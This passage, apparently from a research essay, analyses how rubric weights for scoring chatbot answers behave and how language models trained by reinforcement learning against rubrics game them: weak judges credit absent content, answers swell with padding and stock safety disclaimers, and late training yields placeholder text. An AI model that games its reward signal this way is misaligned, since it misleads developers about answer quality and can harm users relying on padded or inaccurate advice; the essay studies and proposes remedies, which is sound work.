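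Overlapping items cause a different problem. If two items always occur together and their combined effect is 1.2, then weights of 0.6 and 0.6, 1.2 and 0, or 2 and −0.8 all fit the labels equally well, but they give different scores to an answer that meets only one of the items. If the overlap is strong but incomplete, the weights can be estimated less precisely. A correlation of 0.9 between two items makes the uncertainty in each weight 2.3 times as large as it would be if the items were unrelated, so reaching the same precision takes about five times as many labels.

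Overlap seems to be common in rubrics that language models write. Liu and colleagues randomly deleted one to three items from the rubrics in an existing data set and retrained a reward model each time. Its accuracy fell from 95.65 per cent by at most 0.42 points. The deleted items added little to the prediction, so the preferences provided little evidence of how much weight each one deserved.

Fitted weights also go out of date when the policy, the answers or the judge model changes. Suppose half of all answers truly meet an item, and a judge marks the item as met in 90 per cent of those answers and 60 per cent of the rest. An answer then has a 60 per cent chance of truly meeting the item if this judge marks it as met and a 20 per cent chance if it does not, a gap of 40 points. For a better judge, with rates of 95 and 5 per cent, the gap is 90 points. A weight fitted to the first judge's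 marks would be less than half the size it should be for the better judge.

A short list is quick to refit. Mu and colleagues could fit their weights on a laptop in a couple of minutes, and after a change of policy they could rewrite the rankings instead of hiring annotators again. When they added their rule to a reward model trained on outdated safety labels, unnecessary refusals fell by 10 per cent.

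### Replacing the preference with a result

The same method works if the label is something that happened later, such as whether a client used a report or whether a patient reached hospital in time. The chance of a good result becomes

1 ÷ [ 1 + e^−(constant + weighted sum of the item marks) ]

The constant reflects how often results are good when an answer meets none of the items. Researchers have tested rules such as HEART and the HCR-20 against such results.

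Mu and colleagues tested their fitted rubrics for language models by measuring compliance with a policy, while Xie, Liu and Xu, each with colleagues, measured agreement with preferences. Xu and colleagues also used their rubrics to train a chatbot, whose score rose from 28.2 to 35.4 on IFBench, a test in which a program checks whether an answer obeyed its instructions. A program's check is firmer evidence than another reader's opinion, but it covers only instructions that a program can verify.

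Huang and colleagues came closer to using a later outcome, since their simulated users' emotions change as the conversation goes on, but the simulation is a weak substitute for a person. The same chatbot succeeded in 72, 88 or 30 per cent of conversations, depending on which of three language models judged them, though it beat the older methods under all three. Fifteen annotators with a background in psychology also chose its replies 51.5 per cent of the time, against about 24 per cent for each of two rivals. The annotators were observers, and nobody asked the people in distress how they felt the following week.

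The consulting benchmark based one of its weightings on whether reports were accepted. Acceptance is closer to practical use than a preference between two answers, but a client can accept a report that leads to a bad decision.

A developer who can follow up only a few cases would do better to test the total score than to refit the weights. With about 85 cases, a test will detect a correlation of 0.3 between score and result four times out of five, however many items the rubric has. Fitting 11 weights by Dawes's rule would take at least 165 cases, all from one conversation. The 85 cases can come from different conversations, although scores from different rubrics are only roughly comparable. But 85 cases are far too few for a rare harm, because a harm that occurs in 1 per cent of cases would appear about once.

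The follow-up also needs a fair comparison. People with serious symptoms ask different questions from people with mild ones, and they fare worse whatever the chatbot tells them. Assigning each user at random to one of two answers would, on average, balance the severity of symptoms between the two groups.

A developer with enough outcome data on rubric items that recur across conversations could fit the weights twice, once to preferences and once to later outcomes. If an item that rewards reassurance got a weight of 0.8 from preferences and −0.3 from outcomes, the developer should stop rewarding reassurance.

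## When the scored model is trained against the rule

The flat maximum applies to cases that already exist. A patient's albumin level doesn't change because a committee gave it a point, and the students in Dawes's data sets had earned their grades before anyone chose the weights. But the weights do affect a language model in training. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, so after a few hundred steps the model writes different answers from the ones on which the developer checked the rubric. An error in the weights that hardly affects a ranking of existing answers can then make the model's new answers much worse.

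### The same error before and after training

Suppose an answer's quality is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is how much relevant content it covers and x₂ is how clear it is. The rubric's writer overrates content and scores answers by 2x₁ + x₂. If x₁ and x₂ each have a variance of 1 across existing answers and a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the covariance of score and quality is 4.5 and their variances are 7 and 3, so their correlation is 4.5 ÷ √21, or 0.98. If the scores follow a bell curve, a developer who picks the highest-scoring of many existing answers gets, on average, 98 per cent of the improvement over an average answer that picking the best one would give.

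Training changes the answers themselves, within limits set by the room in an answer and the model's capacity. One simple limit is x₁² + x₂² = 1, with both qualities measured from the untrained model's level. Each further gain in one quality then requires a larger loss in the other. The score is highest at x₁ = 0.89 and x₂ = 0.45, where overall quality is 1.34. The best possible is 1.41, so the rubric's error lowers overall quality by 5 per cent.

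If the effort per unit of gain instead stays constant, and content takes 1.5 times as much effort as clarity, the limit becomes 1.5x₁ + x₂ = 1, where neither x₁ nor x₂ can be negative. Putting all the effort into clarity gives a score of 1 and a quality of 1. Putting it all into content gives x₁ = 0.67, a score of 1.33 and a quality of 0.67. Training favours content because it scores higher, so the same rubric now loses 33 per cent of the achievable quality.

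That loss appears abruptly as the weight on content changes. With a weight of 1.4, training puts everything into clarity and loses nothing, but with a weight of 1.6 it loses the full third. The two weights give scores that correlate at 0.999 on existing answers, so it would be hard to tell from records of those answers which weight to use.

A quality that the rubric omits is harder to protect. Suppose overall quality is x₁ + x₂ + x₃, where x₃ is conciseness, the three have equal variances, and every pair correlates 0.5. A rubric that scores only x₁ and x₂, weighted correctly, correlates 4 ÷ √18, or 0.94, with overall quality. But because conciseness earns no points, training can sacrifice it entirely.

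| Rubric | What the developer does | Share of attainable improvement lost |
|---|---|---|
| Overrates content | Picks the best of many existing answers | 2% |
| Overrates content | Trains, with rising costs | 5% |
| Overrates content | Trains, with constant costs | 33% |
| Omits conciseness | Picks the best of many existing answers | 6% |
| Omits conciseness | Trains, with rising costs | 18% |
| Omits conciseness | Trains, with constant costs and conciseness half as costly as the rest | 50% |

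These limits are invented, and nobody knows the real trade-offs inside a language model. They are also lenient in one respect, because they keep every quality at or above its starting level, whereas a real model can become less concise.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens. In the regressional variant, selecting the highest score also selects for the difference between the score and the goal, as in the 2 per cent loss above. In the extremal variant, a relation that holds for ordinary cases fails for extreme ones. In the causal variant, the item is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, so raising the item doesn't advance the goal.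 In the adversarial variant, someone with different aims learns the rule and adapts to it. The flat maximum limits only the regressional loss.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, study how people respond to a scoring rule they know when they can choose where to spend their effort. A student, for example, can raise a homework mark by studying or by copying. They prove that if any reasonable rule can encourage the effort its author wants, a simple weighted sum can too. But the weights have to reflect how much work each kind of effort takes. If copying earns the same marks as studying for less work, no set of weights will encourage studying, and the rule's author needs to score a different item.

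Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made an early measurement of this effect for reward models. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment, trained others to imitate it, and optimized answers against the imitations. According to the summary in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the score the stand-in gave the answers rose and then fell as optimization continued.

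### Credit for things the answer does not contain

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the same pattern in rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each subject they trained it once with a weak judge model, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger and more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same answers against the same rubrics, but their scores were not used in training.

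Every 25 steps, the researchers took the items that the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share of their total weight came from items that all three reference models rejected.

| Subject | Weak judge, first check | Weak judge, last check | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15 to 21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19 to 28% |

Late in training, about two-thirds of the newly credited weight in medicine was for things that none of the three reference models could find in the answers. The table covers only new credits, so the 65 per cent figure is not the share of the final medical score that was false. The weak judge's score kept rising while the reference models' score levelled off. Versions of the policy with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same increase of about 25 points in medicine as the 7-billion version, so using a larger model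 did not prevent the problem.

HealthBench provided a partly independent check because it used different items and a different judge model. The model trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4 to 29.3 per cent by step 200, then fell to 27.7, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper reports a quarter). The model trained with the strong judge reached 31.9 per cent and stayed close to that score.

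The reference judges are themselves models, so errors they share with the training judges would not appear in these figures. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all of the judges with about 3,200 pass-or-fail marks from experts in each subject. On a scale of agreement from 0 to 100 that weights passes and fails equally, the reference judges reached 79 to 81. The strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reached 80, and the weak one, GPT-4o-mini, reached 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The weak judge's gap of four to six points mattered a great deal once a model trained against it, though it might look acceptable in a test on fixed answers.

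A language model sorted 53,447 of the wrong credits by cause. In 36 per cent, the judge credited an answer that met only some of an item's requirements. In 35 per cent, it credited something the answer only implied, and in 29 per cent it accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions.

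*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives an example of such a credit. A patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure, and whether the schedule differs by region. One rubric item requires asking where the patient lives. The answer mentions only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the item as met.

To see how much the credit depended on the content, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever the item required. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0 per cent of the items, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini credited 69.8 per cent. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, 93.1 and 95.0 per cent of the credits remained, respectively. Deleting the required content therefore had some effect, but most of the credits remained. A single wrong credit can also reverse the direction of training, because the training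 method reinforces answers that score above their group's average, and one undeserved credit can lift a poor answer above it.

Reference panels are too expensive for many developers, and Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't need one. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, had the model write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was removed. This drop in probability shrinks as the model learns to do what the rubric asks without being prompted. The measure tracked the reference panel's score in all four runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, it stopped improving within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, while the training score never gave a reason to stop.

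### A correct judge with an incomplete rubric

Better marking solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one trained under the strong medical judge on 500 prompts. When the three reference models judged with the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts. When the same three judged without it, they preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. (Their published counts, which leave out ties, give 86.3 and 82.2 per cent.)

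The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7. The last two columns show the same comparison on HealthBench questions.

| Quality | Original | Trained | Original, HealthBench | Trained, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
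| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

The judges without a rubric had instructions that favoured the original model's shorter answers. The instructions listed the five qualities and required an answer that listed many things and got several wrong to score below a shorter, fully accurate one. But the change in length does not depend on their judgment, since the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

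A plausible reason is that the rubrics mostly reward including things. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 rubric items, and 90.2 per cent of the weight went to things an answer should include, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, while 8.6 per cent went to being correct or avoiding something. During training, the share of inclusion items met by the model being trained rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of other items it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The biggest gain, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent, was on items asking for safety disclaimers, which a model can meet with the same sentence every time.

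Conciseness behaved like the unlisted quality in the worked example, except that it fell well below its starting level. As the model satisfied more inclusion items on a given prompt, its answers contained more false claims, largely because they contained more claims overall. The proportion of claims that were false hardly changed.

This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody rebalanced the rubrics and repeated the training. They also ran each configuration only once. The HealthBench comparison somewhat supports the explanation. Its rubrics put 22.5 per cent of their weight on correctness and avoidance, and judges without a rubric preferred the original model in 57 per cent of the untied pairs on its prompts, compared with 82 per cent on the other prompts. However, the two sets of prompts differ in more than the balance of their rubrics.

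### Dropping items at random

One remedy, which Yang, Guo and colleagues call rubric dropout, keeps the rubric unchanged but uses only part of it at a time. At each training step, a program makes a new random selection of items to remove, always keeping at least three, and scores all the answers to a prompt on the remaining items.

On average, dropping half of the items halves every answer's lead over its group and leaves the order unchanged, but some leads vary more than others. An answer that leads by 6 points because of a single 6-point item keeps the whole lead half the time and loses it otherwise, so its lead has a standard deviation of 3 points. If the 6 points come from six separate items, the standard deviation is only 1.2. A trick that satisfies one item therefore gives a much noisier training signal than a broadly better answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as motivation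 for the method and don't claim to have shown that it is why the method works.

The experiment used GPT-4o-mini as the judge to train three sizes of Qwen3. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least twenty times as much, marked answers to questions from other sources. The figures are Claude's average percentage scores between steps 400 and 600.

| Model and subject | All items | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
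|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion parameters, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion parameters, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion parameters, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropping items never did worse in this table, and the score on the training questions barely changed. At 60 per cent, which the researchers tried only in medicine with the largest model, the result was half a point below the run with all items. The run with all items produced increasingly uniform text. Late in training, its science answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them hit the length limit.

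But dropout only slows the decline. In science, the largest model fell 21.5 points from its peak of 67.5 with all items, and 16.4 points from its peak of 69.8 with half of them dropped. A developer who had Claude check the model every 20 steps and stopped at the peak would have gained far more than dropout gained over the full run, though choosing the stopping point on the test questions somewhat overstates that gain. Dropout is most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop training.

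Overlapping items weaken the method. If two items reward the same behaviour and each has a one-half chance of removal, both are removed only a quarter of the time, and otherwise at least one remains to reward it. Dropping items with similar wording together improved the results further at every model size. Giving more weight to the items on which a group's answers differed most lowered the largest model's medical score to 27.0, below the 28.2 for the untouched rubric. This weighting concentrates the training pressure, perhaps on the items that the model is learning to game.

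### Repairing rubrics before training

Dropout can't reward a quality that no item mentions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find such gaps first. One language model tries to write a bad answer that meets every item. A judge model checks that the answer gets full marks, and another model confirms that its flaw is real and serious. A fourth step revises the rubric until the bad answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the valid items remain. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

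In one example, a rubric checks only whether the answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric adds a check on the location.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the repaired rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs with recorded preferences. The preferred answer scored higher in 77.1 per cent of pairs, compared with 70.1 per cent for unrepaired rubrics and 74.0 per cent for the best rival method. When a model described possible flaws without writing a flawed answer, the figure was 71.7 per cent, and in two of the nine sets the result was worse than with no repair. The number of items hardly grew (from 4.4 to 4.7 on one benchmark), so the gain came from better items rather than longer rubrics. All items had equal weights.

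The effect on training was smaller. Models trained on repaired rubrics for 2,000 prompts did best in 13 of 15 comparisons judged by GPT-4.1. On a measure that corrects for answer length, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the repaired rubrics won 24.3 per cent of comparisons with a reference model's answers, against 22.8 per cent with the best rival rubrics and 15.6 per cent before training. For a stronger 4-billion-parameter model, the corresponding win rates were 42.4, 42.2 and 40.0 per cent.

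This is indirect evidence against gaming, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues say, because they did not measure false credits during training. The method can also repair only flaws that one language model thinks of and another recognises. It would probably catch a missing penalty for padding, but it would not catch reassurance that sounds right to everyone and delays a trip to hospital.

### Changing items and weights during training

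A rubric repaired in advance can still become outdated, because the model's mistakes change as it learns. *RuACT* (2026), by researchers at Zhejiang University and Huawei, shows how quickly items stop working. If all eight answers to a prompt meet an item, or all eight fail it, the item has no influence on which answers training reinforces. While a small model trained on medical questions, 35.7 per cent of the item checks were unanimous passes and 25.2 per cent were unanimous fails. Changing the items' weights could not have made any difference in these checks, which made up 61 per cent of the total.

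Dead items that every answer fails need different treatment from those that every answer passes. When the researchers put 100 of the failed items into the prompt, one at a time, the untrained model met them 91 per cent of the time, up from 1 per cent. The model could do what the items required but rarely did it unprompted. So their method briefly shows the failed items to a copy of the model and trains the model to imitate the copy if the copy's answer beats the whole group. When every answer passes an item, the method splits it into narrower items that share its weight and keeps those on which the answers differ.

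Splitting the rubric items into narrower ones raised the average score on four medical and science benchmarks from 56.5 to 59.1 per cent, with a model as judge. On new answers, the ranking by score agreed with an independent judge model's assessment of quality 57.7 per cent of the time with the original items and 60.8 per cent with the narrower ones. As a control, the researchers shuffled the narrower items. The scores then separated even more pairs of answers, but agreement fell to 53.6 per cent, so items that distinguish between answers can still push training in a worse direction.

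Fan and Yoon change both the weights and the wording of rubric items during training. For each item, the judge gives separate marks for whether the answer meets the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether evidence supports it, and only the lowest mark counts. After each stage, groups of items that the model being trained fails more often than average gain weight and the rest lose some, within bounds that stop a minor item from outranking an essential one. A language model also proposes clearer wording for ambiguous items, which is kept only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a panel of models without changing the requirement. In the HealthBench runs, 45 per cent of the items changed at least once.

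On PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe, the method raised accuracy by 6.0 to 20.4 points over training with a fixed rubric. These gains are firmer evidence than a judge's rating. But the training rubric included the correct answer, and for one of the three models, a different training algorithm that left the rubric unchanged did almost as well, scoring 76.6 per cent to the method's 76.8. On the hard part of HealthBench, the gains were about 2.5 to 3.2 points.

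Part of the gain may come from the reward formula rather than the revisions. The formula multiplies the rubric score by a factor between one half and 1, depending on whether the answer is relevant, coherent and concise. This directly penalizes padding, the fault that Mahmoud and colleagues found. Fan and Yoon kept this factor in every version they tested with a component removed, so its share of the gain is unknown.

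The revised rubric barely improved a new model. When Fan and Yoon trained a fresh model on the final items and weights, it scored 9.0 per cent on the hard HealthBench questions, compared with 8.8 before training, 10.6 after ordinary training on the physicians' original rubric, and 13.0 with the full method. The final rubric reflected what one model still got wrong late in its training, and a model early in training apparently needs a different one. As with the other remedies, each result comes from a single training run.

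### Whether fitting to outcomes would help

Outcome data would correct some of the errors in the worked example. A regression on enough cases would show that content and clarity matter equally, so the weights of 2 and 1 would become 1 and 1. Training would then reach the best attainable quality under both kinds of cost, eliminating the 5 and 33 per cent losses.

The third quality, conciseness, would still be at risk. It correlates with content and clarity in the existing answers, so when a regression leaves it out, part of its effect is included in their weights, which become 1.33 instead of 1. The fitted rule predicts outcomes slightly better than before, but the two weights are still equal, and the rule still doesn't reward the model for staying concise.

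Fitting can also give weight to items that have no effect on the outcome. Suppose careful writers tend both to cite a guideline and to give advice that works out well, but the citation itself does nothing for the patient. Let the citing score be care plus random noise and the result be care plus separate noise, with all three independent and equal in variance. Citing then has a correlation of 0.5 with the result, which would make it one of the better items in any rule, and a fitted weight of 0.5. If training raises the citing score by 2 without making the model more careful, the rule predicts an improvement of 1, but the actual improvement is zero. More data would only make the estimate of the 0.5 weight more precise.

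Many of the rules that beat expert judgment contain items that can be changed without changing the outcome they predict. Low albumin is a warning sign in the Hodgkin's disease score, but an infusion of albumin would lower the score without treating the cancer. The score works because doctors use it to forecast and do not treat patients by trying to improve it. Parole and violence tools are further protected because they include items such as age and previous convictions, which nobody can change. But every item in a rubric for chatbot answers concerns text that training can alter.

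Gao, Schulman and Hilton provide the most direct evidence that fitting a rule is not enough to keep it accurate under optimization. They trained reward models on the judgments of a stand-in for human raters, but when they optimized answers against those models, the models' scores diverged from the stand-in's. Optimization does not ruin every fitted rule, however. Mu and colleagues trained a chatbot against a rule with fitted weights, and researchers who read its answers found that it still followed the safety policy. That rule had about twenty inputs that described the wanted behaviour directly, which probably left less room for shortcuts than a long list of desirable facts.

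Developers with outcome data could use two safeguards that rubric writers can't. They could randomly assign users to answers with or without a citation to test whether citing a guideline changes users' outcomes. They could also record what happens after users follow the trained model's answers and check whether higher scores still go with better outcomes. They would have to repeat the second check because the model keeps changing during training. In the medical run with dropout switched off, the stronger judge's score peaked at about step 240, long before anyone could have learned how a patient fared.
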